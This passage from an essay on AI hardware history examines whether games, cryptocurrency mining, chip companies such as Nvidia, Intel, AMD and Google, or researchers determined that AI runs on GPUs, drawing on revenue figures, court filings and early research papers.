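If a GPU carries no more fixed cost than a CPU, *T* in the same equation is four years, and the GPU needs to be only 2.4 times faster to be the better choice when CPUs improve by 48% a year, or 1.2 times faster when they improve by 8%. Nvidia measured a speed-up of more than 35 times on AlexNet, the neural network that won the main image-recognition contest in 2012. If researchers had wanted their own chip and bought 5,000 of them, the design cost would have been $6,000 per chip.

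Games remained Nvidia's main business for years after AlexNet. They brought in more than half of its $9.7 billion revenue in the year to January 2018, according to *In the Matter of NVIDIA Corporation* (2022), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In that same year, Nvidia introduced a data-centre chip with its first matrix units, the Tensor Cores, which gamers had no use for.

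The change since then has been enormous. The table's 2019 and 2020 figures come from Smith's *NVIDIA Reports Q2 FY2021 Earnings* (2020), the 2023 and 2024 figures from Nvidia's *Q4FY24 CFO Commentary*, the 2025 figures from Futurum Research's *NVIDIA Q3 FY 2026* (2025), and the 2026 figures from Nvidia's latest results.

| Quarter ending | Gaming ($ billion) | Data centres ($ billion) | Total ($ billion) | Data centres' share |
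|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 25% |
| July 2020 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 45% |
| January 2023 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 6.1 | 60% |
| January 2024 | 2.9 | 18.4 | 22.1 | 83% |
| October 2025 | 4.3 | 51.2 | 57.0 | 90% |
| October 2026 | not reported | 107.6 | 115.8 | 93% |

Nvidia's data-centre revenue first overtook its gaming revenue in the quarter to July 2020, but only because the company had just bought the networking firm Mellanox. Smith calculates that without Mellanox's products, data-centre revenue would have been a little over $1.2 billion, well behind gaming. Gaming then regained the lead. A copy of Nvidia's annual report on Hugging Face gives data-centre revenue of $15.0 billion for the year to January 2023, up 41%, and gaming revenue of $9.1 billion, down 27%. These figures imply that gaming was still Nvidia's largest business in the year to January 2022, with revenue of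 about $12.4 billion against about $10.6 billion for data centres. That year ended less than a year before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

Nvidia stopped publishing a separate figure for games in early 2026, when it merged them with cars, workstations and its other smaller businesses (Our World in Data, *NVIDIA's quarterly revenue by market segment*, 2026). *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) puts that whole group at about $8.2 billion, so gaming now supplies at most about 7% of revenue. Gaming revenue may well be growing, but it is now too small to pay for the AI chips.

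On 1 January 2018 Nvidia also changed the software licence for its GeForce gaming cards to forbid their use in data centres, except for cryptocurrency mining. Companies that wanted to run AI in a data centre now had to buy Nvidia's more expensive professional chips. The Ninth Circuit's *E. Ohman J:or Fonder AB v. NVIDIA Corp* (2023), an appeals court ruling in a suit by Nvidia's shareholders, describes the change in its summary of their complaint.

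### Cryptocurrency miners as GPU buyers

Miners maintain a cryptocurrency's record of payments by competing to solve a puzzle, and the winner receives new coins. They can only solve it by trying one number after another, so a miner's profit depends on how many attempts the hardware makes per second and how much electricity it uses.

Each attempt at Bitcoin's puzzle runs the same short calculation on a small block of data and needs almost no memory. In 2009, Bitcoin's first year, people mined on ordinary CPUs, which could make around ten million attempts per second. From 2010 miners moved to gaming GPUs, which could make several hundred million. The first machines built around chips that could only mine Bitcoin reached customers in early 2013 and could make more than 60 billion. HotHardware's *SEC Slaps NVIDIA With A $5.5M Fine* notes that most Bitcoin miners had switched to such hardware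 by 2017.

Mining also made GPU prices volatile. According to the shareholders' complaint, AMD's GPUs sold for up to three times their usual price in late 2013. Five months after the peak, Bitcoin had lost more than 70% of its value, demand had collapsed, and miners were selling used cards cheaply. Dedicated Bitcoin chips were already on sale, so much of the demand for GPUs probably came from people mining newer coins such as Litecoin, whose prices moved with Bitcoin's. The complaint, however, attributes the whole rise and fall to Bitcoin.

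Ethereum, which launched in 2015, kept miners on GPUs for much longer because its designers had made its puzzle depend on memory. Each attempt had to read 64 blocks of 128 bytes from unpredictable places in a file of more than a gigabyte, a total of 8,192 bytes. For a gaming card with a memory bandwidth of 256 gigabytes per second, this sets a limit of

$$\frac{256{,}000{,}000{,}000}{8{,}192} \approx 31 \text{ million attempts per second},$$

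however fast its arithmetic is. A dedicated chip needed the same kind of memory, so it could offer only a modest advantage, and a modest advantage takes very large sales to repay a design. A few companies sold dedicated Ethereum machines from 2018, but GPUs remained in wide use.

The price of Ether, Ethereum's currency, rose from under $10 at the start of 2017 to nearly $800 a year later. Nvidia's gaming revenue was 52% higher in the quarter to July 2017 than a year before, and 25% higher in the quarter to October. The SEC found that Nvidia had information, including reports from its sales staff in China, that cryptocurrency mining was a significant factor in this growth. Nvidia had launched a separate line of mining processors, partly to protect the supply of cards for gamers. It told investors that mining affected sales of that line, but not that it affected sales of gaming cards. In May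 2022 Nvidia agreed to pay a $5.5 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

Nobody outside Nvidia knows exactly how much miners spent on its cards. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors that "Crypto is small for us", according to BNN Bloomberg's *nvidia shareholders hit the jackpot theyre suing anyway* (2026). FinanceFeeds' *Judge Certifies Nvidia Investor Class in Crypto Mining Revenue Lawsuit* cites an estimate of about $1.95 billion from the court filings. That equals a fifth of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2018, though the boom lasted longer than a year. When the boom ended, shops had too many cards. In November 2018 Nvidia forecast a 7% fall in quarterly revenue from a year earlier, and its shares lost 28.5% in two trading days. Shareholders sued, and Nvidia has agreed to settle for $290 million without admitting wrongdoing, according to Borja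 (2026), in *Nvidia agrees to $290 million settlement over 2018 crypto mining GPU sales*. A judge still has to approve the deal, according to Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Agrees to Pay $290 Million to Settle 2018 Lawsuit*.

Mining boomed again in 2021, and Nvidia again sold special mining cards. Revenue from the cards fell from $105 million to $24 million in the quarter to January 2022, according to CoinDesk's *Nvidia Failed to Disclose Crypto Mining Revenue Impact in 2018, SEC Says* (2022). In September 2022 Ethereum replaced mining with a system in which people who deposit coins verify the payments, abruptly ending the largest use of GPUs in cryptocurrency. Nvidia's gaming revenue in the quarter to January 2023 was 46% lower than a year earlier. The end of Ethereum mining was probably one reason, but lockdowns in China also hurt sales, and demand from the pandemic years was fading.

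Cryptocurrency miners clearly added to Nvidia's income, but they probably had little influence on the design of its chips. Their demand came in bursts of a year or two, shorter than the time it takes to develop a new chip, and Nvidia treated them partly as a threat to its supply of chips for gamers.

Cryptocurrency miners' more lasting contribution to AI was in data centres. CoreWeave began in 2017 as an Ethereum mining company called Atlantic Crypto, then rented out GPUs for other work and became one of the largest cloud companies specializing in AI. Blackwood lists it among the first five operators of Nvidia's newest racks, alongside Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Nebius. Most of its old mining cards would be of little use for large language models, which need more memory and much faster links between chips, but the company knew how to buy, power and cool GPUs by the thousand. Some Bitcoin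 miners, who had no GPUs to reuse, also turned to AI because they owned buildings with large electricity connections. Core Scientific, for example, now houses CoreWeave's equipment. These companies made it easier to install GPUs quickly, but they entered the business after AI developers had settled on the GPU.

### Why Bitcoin left the GPU and most of AI stayed

Bitcoin miners and AI researchers both adopted gaming GPUs around 2010. Both had work that divides into many small parallel steps, and sales to gamers had made the cards cheap. Miners had largely abandoned GPUs within about four years, while most AI developers still use them. The low price can explain why both groups adopted GPUs, but it doesn't explain why only the miners abandoned them.

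One difference is that Bitcoin's calculation never changes. Altering it would require agreement across the whole network and would make the miners' machines worthless. A designer can therefore wire the calculation permanently into silicon and leave out everything else. AI changes too quickly for this. Google's first TPU went into service in 2015, and researchers invented the transformer two years later. A chip hard-wired for the speech-recognition networks of 2015 would have been useless for language models, whereas the TPU's grid could also multiply the transformer's matrices.

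Bitcoin mining and AI also differ in their software. A Bitcoin miner needs one small program, so moving to a new chip costs almost nothing in Thompson and Spanuth's terms. AI developers have large programs that change constantly, and at $11 per line, the cost of rewriting them soon rivals the cost of designing the chip. Bitcoin miners also benefit from a faster chip immediately. The network makes its puzzle harder as total capacity grows, so miners who keep old hardware earn less each month and must switch to new chips or stop mining.

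Ethereum miners stayed on GPUs for seven years because dedicated chips could not avoid the cost of memory, even though the calculation was also fixed and the miners also had simple software and strong incentives to switch. AI needs a great deal of memory bandwidth too, especially for inference, which may partly explain why GPUs have lasted in AI. Nvidia and its competitors buy similar memory, and a special design has less to gain where memory limits performance.

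The contrast with Bitcoin is also only partial, because Google, the largest buyer with a clear view of its own future demand, moved much of its AI work to its own chips. It could justify this because it expected to need so many. For a chip 15 to 30 times faster than a CPU, roughly what Google measured, Thompson and Spanuth's equation gives a break-even volume of 110,000 to 140,000 chips if CPUs improve by 48% a year, but only 19,000 to 23,000 if they improve by 8%. These figures assume a cheap PC processor, and Google was replacing much more expensive server CPUs, so its real threshold was probably lower. Other AI developers have in a sense left the gaming GPU too, since Nvidia added matrix units to its GPUs, but they bought the replacement from Nvidia.

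### Did games decide, or only make GPUs cheap?

A cheap chip doesn't necessarily become an AI chip. Thompson and Spanuth point out that virtually every computer contained a GPU, yet only the most determined programmers used one for anything but graphics until better tools arrived, above all Nvidia's CUDA software. The Cell processor, which IBM, Sony and Toshiba developed, reached a mass market in 2006 in the PlayStation 3 games console. It could do a great deal of arithmetic in parallel, but it was hard to program, and its makers discontinued the line three years later. Gamers also financed AMD's GPUs, which according to the shareholders' complaint were the best available for cryptocurrency mining in 2013, but most AI researchers bought Nvidia's.

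The dates alone almost rule out cryptocurrency as the reason AI adopted GPUs. AlexNet won the ImageNet contest using GPUs in 2012, and every later winner used them too. The SEC found that mining had no meaningful effect on demand for Nvidia's GPUs before the financial year that began in early 2017. By then Google had been running its own AI chips for two years. Without cryptocurrency, AI would almost certainly run on the same kinds of chip today, although CoreWeave, which began as a cryptocurrency miner, might not exist.

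Games pass the counterfactual test much better. Without them, somebody else would have had to finance a cheap parallel processor by about 2010, and AI investors were in no position to do so. Thompson and Spanuth report that venture capitalists put about $113 million into AI chip start-ups in 2016, three times as much as the year before. At $30 million to $80 million per design, that would have paid for between one and four chip designs. By then, four years after AlexNet, everyone in the field knew that neural networks worked. Before AlexNet, most computer vision researchers preferred other methods, and hardly anyone would have paid for a chip to run neural networks.

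Google could have afforded to develop its own chip, but it built its TPU only after advances in speech recognition, and researchers had made much of that progress with GPUs. Scientific computing might have supported a parallel chip, at a higher price and in smaller numbers. CPU makers might also have added more parallel arithmetic to their products. So without games, neural networks would probably have succeeded some years later, on chips that multiplied matrices but had a different history. Thompson and Spanuth go further, writing that without faster hardware deep learning "would still be in the doldrums". That seems too strong as a claim about games, since it would hold only if no other market would ever have paid for the hardware.

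Other markets still subsidize AI chips less visibly, by helping to pay for the factories. A plant for the most advanced chips cost about $7 billion in 2017, and the number of companies that could afford one had fallen from 25 to 4 in little more than a decade. TSMC makes chips for phones as well as for AI, and companies sold five times as many smartphones as PCs that year. Google's TPU was never sold to gamers, but it benefits from manufacturing methods that phone buyers helped to pay for. Those methods matter in the long run because a specialized design brings a large gain only once. *The Decline of GPT's and Feasibility of Specialization*, a set of course slides by Andrews, summarizes 2019 work by Fuchs and Wentzlaff, who found that most later improvements in specialized chips came from better transistors.

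The bulk buyers are now AI companies and the clouds that serve them. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) splits the latest quarter's data-centre revenue into $60.1 billion from the largest cloud companies and $47.5 billion from smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses. At this scale, fixed costs are no longer much of an obstacle. A $1 billion design would cost less than 1% of what customers spend on Nvidia's data-centre products in three months. Small markets can explain why nobody built a dedicated AI chip for researchers in 2010, but not why most of the money spent on AI chips still goes to one company.

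## The view that chip companies decide

In most years since 2012, AI developers could buy chips from companies other than Nvidia, but those chips rarely ran their existing programs well. According to the view that chip companies decide, this is because a few managers made expensive decisions that limited developers' options before developers had a choice to make. Nvidia turned a graphics chip into a general computing product, Intel dropped its own attempt at one, and Google built an AI chip but for years would not sell it.

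### CUDA on every gaming card

Before 2006, scientists who wanted to use a GPU for anything but graphics had to express their problem as a drawing task. The industry analyst Jon Peddie, in *The evolution to AI GPUs*, dates the change to November 2006, when Nvidia launched the GeForce 8800 GTX. Earlier GPUs had separate processors for the corners of shapes and for pixels. The new card had 128 processors that could do either job or calculations unrelated to graphics. Nvidia's CUDA software let people program them in a form of C, an ordinary programming language.

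Nvidia put CUDA on its gaming cards, although hardly any gamers would use it. It could have kept CUDA for expensive professional cards, such as the one it started selling to scientists in 2007, which had no monitor socket. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, explains in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, from March 2026, that programmers write for machines that many people already own, so "install base defines an architecture". His example is x86, the instruction set of Intel's CPUs, which critics found ugly but which outlived many designs that were more elegant. Nvidia's staff also wrote textbooks and taught university courses.

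Nvidia made sure that programs would carry over from one of its GPUs to the next. Huang told the podcast Acquired in 2023 that this compatibility was the company's only non-negotiable rule, and estimated that 250 to 300 million CUDA GPUs were in use. The makers of AlexNet trained it on two GeForce GTX 580 gaming cards. If Nvidia had reserved CUDA for professional cards, they would have needed a bigger budget or a different method.

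### What the bet cost

Speaking from memory nearly twenty years later, Huang told Fridman that CUDA raised Nvidia's costs by 50% when its gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying to make the products, was 35%. He recalled the company's market value falling from between $6 billion and $8 billion to about $1.5 billion. Nvidia's *Fiscal Year 2010 Form 10-K* (2010), its annual report to US regulators, gives the figures from the time.

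| Year ending | Revenue ($ billion) | Gross margin | Research and development ($ million) | Net profit as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2008 | 4.10 | 45.6% | 692 | 19.5% |
| January 2009 | 3.42 | 34.3% | 856 | −0.9% |
| January 2010 | 3.33 | 35.4% | 909 | −2.0% |

A company with a gross margin of 35% spends $65 to make what it sells for $100. If that cost rises by half, to $97.50, only $2.50 is left. Nvidia had no year in which its gross margin nearly disappeared like this. Its first full year after launching the 8800 GTX ended in January 2008 and was very profitable, though it was still selling older cards.

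The margin fell to about 35% a year later, but Nvidia gave investors other reasons. Faulty packaging in its laptop chips led to a $196 million charge, which took about 6 percentage points off the margin. Write-downs of unsold stock were about $50 million higher than the year before, which took off another 1.5 points. Together these account for two-thirds of the fall, and Nvidia also cited lower prices and a recession. NVIDIA's *2011 Annual Review* (2011) reports a record margin of 48.1% for the quarter to January 2011, when the company was still putting CUDA on its gaming cards.

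CUDA may still have been expensive. Any extra circuitry added to the cost of each chip, and Nvidia did not list that cost separately. But the claim that CUDA alone nearly ruined the company looks exaggerated, since Nvidia's worst years coincided with the financial crisis and the faulty laptop chips.

The research budget is better evidence of commitment. In the year to January 2009, Nvidia's revenue fell by 16%, but it raised research spending by 24%. It added about 500 people to its research departments while cutting about 360 jobs across the company. When Nvidia announced its results that February, Huang said he wanted to conserve cash but keep investing where the company believed it led. The accounts don't show how much of the research spending went to CUDA.

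### How cuDNN tied AI frameworks to Nvidia

AI researchers rarely write CUDA code. They describe a neural network in a framework, such as Caffe in 2014 or PyTorch today, and for each step the framework runs a small program called a kernel. Fast kernels are hard to write because the programmer has to plan how data moves through the chip's memories, and the best plan changes with each new chip. Each framework's developers used to do this work separately.

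*cuDNN* (Chetlur, Woolley and colleagues, 2014) describes a library of ready-made kernels for neural networks that Nvidia offered to developers. Adding the library to Caffe, a deep learning framework, improved performance by 36% on a standard model and reduced memory use. One of the paper's authors worked at the University of California, Berkeley, where Caffe was developed.

A gain of 36% is modest by the standards of chip design, but the library also left framework developers with much less to do when a new chip came out. Nvidia's engineers retuned it for each new GPU, and framework users got the extra speed without changing their programs. A rival had to write an equally good library, persuade each framework's developers to support it, and keep it up to date. According to Peddie, every major framework supported CUDA first by 2017 and treated other platforms as an afterthought.

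### Intel and AMD

Intel saw the threat from GPUs early and had far more money than Nvidia. It began the Larrabee project in 2005 because GPUs were taking a growing share of what PC makers spent on chips, according to IEEE Computer Society's *Intel's fourth graphics attempt*. Larrabee was to have dozens of small x86 cores, each able to process 16 numbers at once. Tom Forsyth, who worked on it, says in Tom's Hardware's *Image Claims to Show 2nd-Gen Intel Larrabee Graphics Card* that Intel wanted something "CPU-like to program, but GPU-like in number crunching power".

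The drawback of this flexibility was that Larrabee did in software much of the drawing that Nvidia did with dedicated circuits. The result was impractical and used too much power, according to PC Perspective's *Intel admits Larabee was 'impractical' and power hungry* (2010), which reports comments by Intel's Tom Piazza.

In November 2009 Intel showed an overclocked Larrabee graphics chip multiplying large matrices at a trillion operations per second. AI would soon need this calculation, but a few weeks later Intel cancelled the consumer product. Its officials saw no strong demand for graphics processors in mainstream computing, according to eWeek's *Intel Shelves 'Larrabee' Graphics Chip*.

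That was a reasonable judgement in 2009. AnandTech's *Intel Kills Larrabee GPU* (2010) lists seismic surveys, supercomputing, universities, defence and finance as the target markets for Nvidia's computing cards at the time, but not AI. It estimates the seismic survey market at $300 million.

Intel turned Larrabee into a product for supercomputers, later called Xeon Phi. Forsyth recalls that an early version used the same chip on nearly the same board but had no monitor connector. Intel therefore could not sell it to gamers, and the chip never had a mass market to fund its development or bring it into students' homes. In 2017 Intel released a Xeon Phi for AI with up to four times the previous version's deep learning throughput, but researchers had to adapt their programs to Intel's library. Intel withdrew the line in 2020.

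By then Intel had bought Habana Labs, the maker of an AI chip called Gaudi, and was developing a large GPU called Ponte Vecchio. Ponte Vecchio reached customers in January 2023 with more than 100 billion transistors spread over 47 pieces of silicon, when Nvidia's H100 was already the standard. Peddie expects Intel's next attempt, Jaguar Shores, to arrive in late 2026 or early 2027. Intel has kept trying, but Xeon Phi, Gaudi and Ponte Vecchio each came with different software, so a programmer who had learned one had to learn much of the next from scratch.

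AMD is a better test of the view that chip companies decide, because it also sold GPUs to gamers, and its GPUs could do arithmetic comparable to Nvidia's. It introduced software for GPU computing, Close to Metal, at about the same time as CUDA. Close to Metal made programmers work with something near the chip's own instructions, and AMD soon replaced it. AMD then backed OpenCL, an open standard meant for every company's chips, and in 2016 released ROCm, its current counterpart to CUDA. An open standard protects programmers from depending on one supplier, but no supplier had as much reason to improve OpenCL as Nvidia had to improve CUDA.

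AMD's first cards for AI, announced in December 2016, were existing graphics designs under new names. The fastest could do 24.6 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which Peddie calls competitive with Nvidia's equivalent. AMD had no separate design for AI and scientific computing until 2020, three years after Nvidia introduced matrix units. AMD was also smaller and had to compete with Intel in CPUs at the same time. Since the markets and the hardware were similar, Nvidia's steadier investment in software is the most plausible reason that researchers chose its cards over AMD's.

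### Google and Amazon become chip designers

Google had much better information in 2013 than Nvidia had in 2006. It could estimate from its voice-search forecast how much work a new chip would have to do, and it asked its engineers for ten times the performance of a GPU at the same cost.

Jouppi and colleagues describe the shortcuts that got the TPU into service in 15 months. Google's engineers put it on a card that fitted into existing servers, and had the server send it instructions instead of having the chip fetch its own. Control circuits took up only 2% of the chip's area. The engineers also knew which programs it would run. Most designers of AI chips were then working on convolutional networks, which made up just 5% of Google's workload.

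Software was less of an obstacle for Google than for Intel. Six programs represented 95% of the TPU's work, and their neural network code came to 5,600 lines in total. At the $11 per line that Thompson and Spanuth assume, rewriting it would cost about $60,000. The much larger applications around these networks stayed on ordinary CPUs. Google still had to write a compiler and drivers, which surely cost far more. But Google also wrote TensorFlow, the framework its researchers used, so it could make TensorFlow work with the new chip without having to persuade anyone outside the company.

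For a decade after the first TPU, no outside company could buy the chip either, however good it was. Google began renting TPUs to cloud customers in 2018, but it has supplied them for data centres run by others only since late 2025. Google had reasons to hold back, since outside customers need support and some of them compete with its own AI models, but selling more chips spreads the cost of designing them. Peddie (2026) reports in *Google accelerates TPU cadence for AI* that Google has gone from a new TPU every two years to two in one year, and that its parent company Alphabet expects capital spending of $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026.

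Amazon entered chip design by buying Annapurna Labs, an Israeli start-up, for a reported $350 million in 2015. Annapurna's engineers first designed chips to handle networking and storage in Amazon's servers. They then designed a CPU, followed by two AI chips, Inferentia for inference and Trainium for training. Amazon announced Trainium in 2020. Like Google, Amazon could fill its own data centres with its chips before it had many outside customers for them.

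### Graphcore had no such customer

Graphcore, a British company founded in 2016, made a distinctive chip called the "intelligence processing unit", which held a model's data in memory spread across more than a thousand small cores. Jon Peddie Research's *SoftBank buys Graphcore* (2024) notes that Graphcore pitched it as more efficient and cost-effective than a GPU. Microsoft signed a contract to buy the chips in 2019, and they were claimed to run some AI tasks up to 16 times faster, according to Techzine's *After Arm adventure, SoftBank acquires British AI firm Graphcore*. Investors valued the company at $2.77 billion in 2020, and it raised almost $700 million in all, according to SiliconANGLE (2024).

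The sales did not follow. Graphcore cut a fifth of its staff, closed its operations in Norway, Japan and South Korea, and in July 2024 sold itself to the Japanese investment company SoftBank. insideHPC's *SoftBank Acquires AI Chip Company Graphcore* (2024) cites estimates of about $600 million for the price. Sifted's *Graphcore acquired by SoftBank after months of speculation* (2024) cites sources who said the price was less than investors had put in.

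Graphcore's $700 million was not much for this business, so its case doesn't show that capital doesn't matter. Nvidia spent more than that on research and development in the year to January 2010, when it was losing money. Graphcore had to fund several generations of chips and a complete set of software with less. It also needed people outside the company to rewrite their programs, which Google and Amazon could largely avoid.

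### Paying for position

Chip companies now compete with money as well as designs. In December 2025 Nvidia made a deal with Groq, a start-up founded by Jonathan Ross, who helped design the first TPU. DIGITIMES's *Nvidia-Groq US$20 billion acquisition* (2026) describes the deal as a non-exclusive licence to Groq's inference technology, worth about $20 billion, with key staff moving to Nvidia. The price was about a third of Nvidia's revenue in the preceding quarter, and nearly thirty times the total Graphcore raised as an independent company.

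Huang gives a technical reason in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026). Groq's chips are fast but serve few users at once, so Nvidia uses its GPUs for the heaviest calculations, including part of decode, and Groq's chips for the rest. He says the companies began working together about six months before the deal and that Nvidia did not want Groq's cloud business. He advises customers whose users mostly don't pay not to buy the Groq racks, since the extra speed would not pay for itself.

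Some former Groq engineers are suing Groq's board, alleging that it handed the technology and the team to Nvidia and kept billions from other shareholders (Downing, 2026, *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal*). Groq now plans to install Nvidia racks based on its own invention. Other companies may still license the design, but the people best able to improve it work for Nvidia. The deal probably brought Groq's idea to far more customers than Groq could have reached, but it also removed an independent competitor.

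Suppliers also invest in their customers. By the end of 2024 Amazon had promised to invest $8 billion in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and Anthropic had agreed to train on Trainium. In November 2025 Nvidia said it would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which committed to buying $30 billion of Nvidia-powered computing capacity from Microsoft. AMD went further in October 2025 by giving OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for a cent each if OpenAI installed enough AMD chips and AMD's share price rose far enough.

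These arrangements cost the supplier less than they appear to. Suppose a company makes chips for $30 and sells them for $100. It invests $1 billion in a customer, who spends the whole sum on its chips. The supplier gets its $1 billion back as revenue, pays $300 million to make the chips, and has in effect bought a $1 billion stake for $300 million. If the customer fails, the supplier has in effect given away the chips. A chipmaker with thin margins cannot afford many such deals, so the deals favour companies that are already very profitable.

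Nvidia also helps its customers borrow. In September 2025 it agreed that until April 2032 it would buy any computing capacity CoreWeave could not sell to others, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion. Lenders can count on that income, so CoreWeave can borrow more easily to buy more GPUs.

Investing in an AI company has not guaranteed that it will use only the investor's chips, though. Google, Amazon and Nvidia have all invested in Anthropic, which uses chips from all three. In April 2026 Huang attributed all the growth in TPUs and Trainium to this one customer. He has an interest in making his competitors' success look like an exception, and Google also trains its own models on TPUs. But if he is even partly right, a few investment decisions have done a lot to keep the alternatives to Nvidia growing.

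Reserved supply may matter more than investments while memory and manufacturing capacity are short. Web Directions' *Jensen Huang*, an interview summary, describes how Nvidia looks for bottlenecks years ahead and secures capacity through partnerships and investments. One such bottleneck is the packaging process that joins a processor to its stacked memory. Huang told Stratechery that Nvidia plans with a couple of hundred suppliers, and that nobody could quickly double any part of the industry's output. He said a one-gigawatt data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion, of which only about $15 billion to $17 billion goes on land, power and the building. A customer spending that much needs the chips to arrive on time, so it can't rely on a rival that has a better design but no reserved memory.

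### Foresight or persistence?

We remember the corporate bets that paid off. *Nvidia*, published by Sequoia Capital, one of the company's first investors, tells its history as a lesson in reasoning from first principles and taking the long view, but plenty of companies that took the long view failed. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, told Stratechery that there were perhaps 10 to 30 parallel computing companies thirty years ago and only Nvidia survived.

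Nvidia nearly failed early on. Huang told Acquired that the company built its first chips around curved surfaces, which proved to be the wrong approach when Microsoft's graphics software settled on triangles. In 1997, with about six months of cash left, Nvidia sent a new chip to production without testing a physical prototype. The chip supported only 8 of the 32 ways of blending colours that Microsoft's software offered, and Nvidia had to persuade game developers to do without the other 24.

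Nvidia's statements from before AI took off are more revealing than its founders' accounts now. In its 2011 review, Nvidia told shareholders that five years earlier it had set out to build both parallel and mobile processors. It expected power to limit the number of computers in large data centres, and energy efficiency to define mobile devices. The first prediction was very accurate, but Nvidia had in mind applications such as drug design and seismic imaging. The same managers bet on mobile processors for much the same reasons, and within about four years Nvidia had given up on selling chips for phones. A reader of the 2011 review alone could not have known which of the two bets would make Nvidia the most valuable company in the world.

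Huang's own account emphasizes persistence more than foresight. He told Acquired that his job is to place the company near a tree so that it can catch the apple when it falls, even if he is "not exactly sure what and when". He calls such undeveloped fields "zero-billion-dollar markets", a phrase he also used in a speech to Caltech students (Tom's Hardware, *Jensen Huang tells Caltech grads to pursue 'zero-billion-dollar markets'*, 2024). The strategy only works for a company that can afford to wait. Nvidia could because gamers kept buying its cards, whether or not anyone used CUDA. Xeon Phi had no such customers, and Graphcore's investors eventually lost patience.

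Nvidia's decisions affected whose chips and software AI developers use, but probably not the type of chip. If Nvidia had not backed CUDA, developers might well be using AMD's chips and software today, or an open standard. They would probably still be using GPUs, because AMD sold similar ones and Intel had a matrix-multiplying chip in the laboratory. Google's decision to build a TPU had a greater effect on the range of designs, since no other large company was making anything like it for its own data centres in 2013.

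Nvidia didn't choose neural networks as the use for its chips, either. Huang says that before 2012 the company was trying to make CUDA good at computer vision, but most of the algorithms then in use suited it badly. Then three researchers at the University of Toronto produced AlexNet, using a method that suited the GPU, and Nvidia's engineers had to work out why it was so effective.

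## The view that researchers decide

For eight years before AlexNet, researchers had run neural networks on graphics cards designed for games. According to the view that researchers decide, chip companies supplied a fast, cheap processor, but its users discovered that neural networks were the best use for it. Since then, those users have increasingly told chip companies what to build.

### Neural networks drawn as pictures

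GPUs became programmable around 2001, according to *The History of AI Cuts Through Visual Computing* (Peddie, 2026). The new programs, called shaders, calculated the colour of each point on the screen, and researchers soon used them to calculate other things.

Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, used a shader to find text in images. Their network classified each 11-by-11 window of an image by whether it showed part of a letter. One window would have used little of the GPU's capacity, so they collected many windows into one matrix and the network's weights into another. They stored both as textures, the images that games paste onto surfaces, and had the card draw a rectangle covering the screen. For each point, the shader multiplied a row of one texture by a column of the other and added up the products, so the finished picture was the matrix product.

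Oh and Jung ran a neural network about 20 times faster on an ATI Radeon 9700 Pro, a gaming card, than on a CPU. Preparing the textures took almost nine-tenths of the card's time, and without that step the card would have been about 190 times faster than the CPU. But they only ran a network they had already trained.

For *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms* (2005), Steinkraus, Buck and Simard trained a small network to read handwritten digits. They made a tougher comparison by testing Intel's optimized mathematics library as well as their own CPU program. The table gives training speeds as multiples of their own CPU program's speed.

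| Hidden neurons | CPU with Intel's library | ATI Radeon X800 | Nvidia GeForce 6800 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 600 | 2.2 | 5.9 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 7.0 | 3.3 |

The ATI card was the fastest but trained networks that made about twice as many errors. It stored numbers with a 16-bit fraction, so a weight near 1 could change only in steps of about 1/65,000. Training makes many tiny adjustments, and the card rounded some of them away. Nvidia's card used 32-bit numbers and was as accurate as the CPU, but it was only 1.5 times faster than Intel's library on the largest network and slower on the smallest.

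That was a small gain for so much awkward programming. Steinkraus and colleagues thought it worthwhile because the alternative was dedicated hardware, which in their experience usually "ends up in disaster". Such hardware was expensive, came with poor software and was obsolete within a few years. A good graphics card cost $200 to $500, and a newer card would run the same program faster. They also considered support vector machines, decision trees and several other methods, but rejected these because they accessed memory too often. So by 2005 researchers were already choosing methods that suited the GPU.

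Convolutional networks slide small filters across an image. *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, a 2006 paper by Chellapilla, Puri and Simard, rewrote this filtering as a product of two large matrices. This made the networks 2.4 to 3.0 times faster on a CPU, while a GPU version was 3.1 to 4.1 times faster than the original, so most of the gain came from better software rather than from the GPU. The matrix method outlasted the GPU program, and the Caffe framework later used it, according to BVLC's *Caffeinated Convolution*. Researchers had turned image recognition into matrix multiplication eleven years before Nvidia sold a chip with matrix units.

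### Stanford's Brook and Nvidia's CUDA

Other researchers wanted to run calculations on GPUs without having to write them as graphics operations. According to Buck and Purcell's *A Toolkit for Computation on GPUs*, more than a dozen papers at the main graphics conferences had used GPUs for non-graphics work by 2004. In *Brook for GPUs*, Buck, Foley and colleagues (2004) presented a programming system developed at Stanford. Brook added a few commands to C for applying one operation to many pieces of data, and its compiler translated them into graphics operations. Buck (2006) pointed out in his doctoral thesis, *Stream computing on graphics hardware*, that a GPU costing a few hundred dollars could do over 60 billion operations per second, far more than an ordinary CPU.

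Ian Buck had moved to Nvidia by 2005 and led the development of CUDA, which also extended C. Nvidia decided to put CUDA on every gaming card, but the idea of programming a GPU this way came largely from a university.

The Stanford research can't explain why Nvidia did so much better than AMD, since both companies could use it. Brook was public, and in 2007 AMD, which had bought ATI, released its own version, Brook+, but few programmers adopted it.

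### Larger networks, 2009–2012

The gains became much larger once researchers could use CUDA. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) worked on deep belief networks, which learn patterns from unlabelled data one layer at a time. They found that multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices on a graphics card took about 20 milliseconds, but only 0.5% of that time was spent calculating and the rest was spent copying data between the computer's main memory and the card. They therefore kept all the network's parameters on the card and sent it training examples in large batches.

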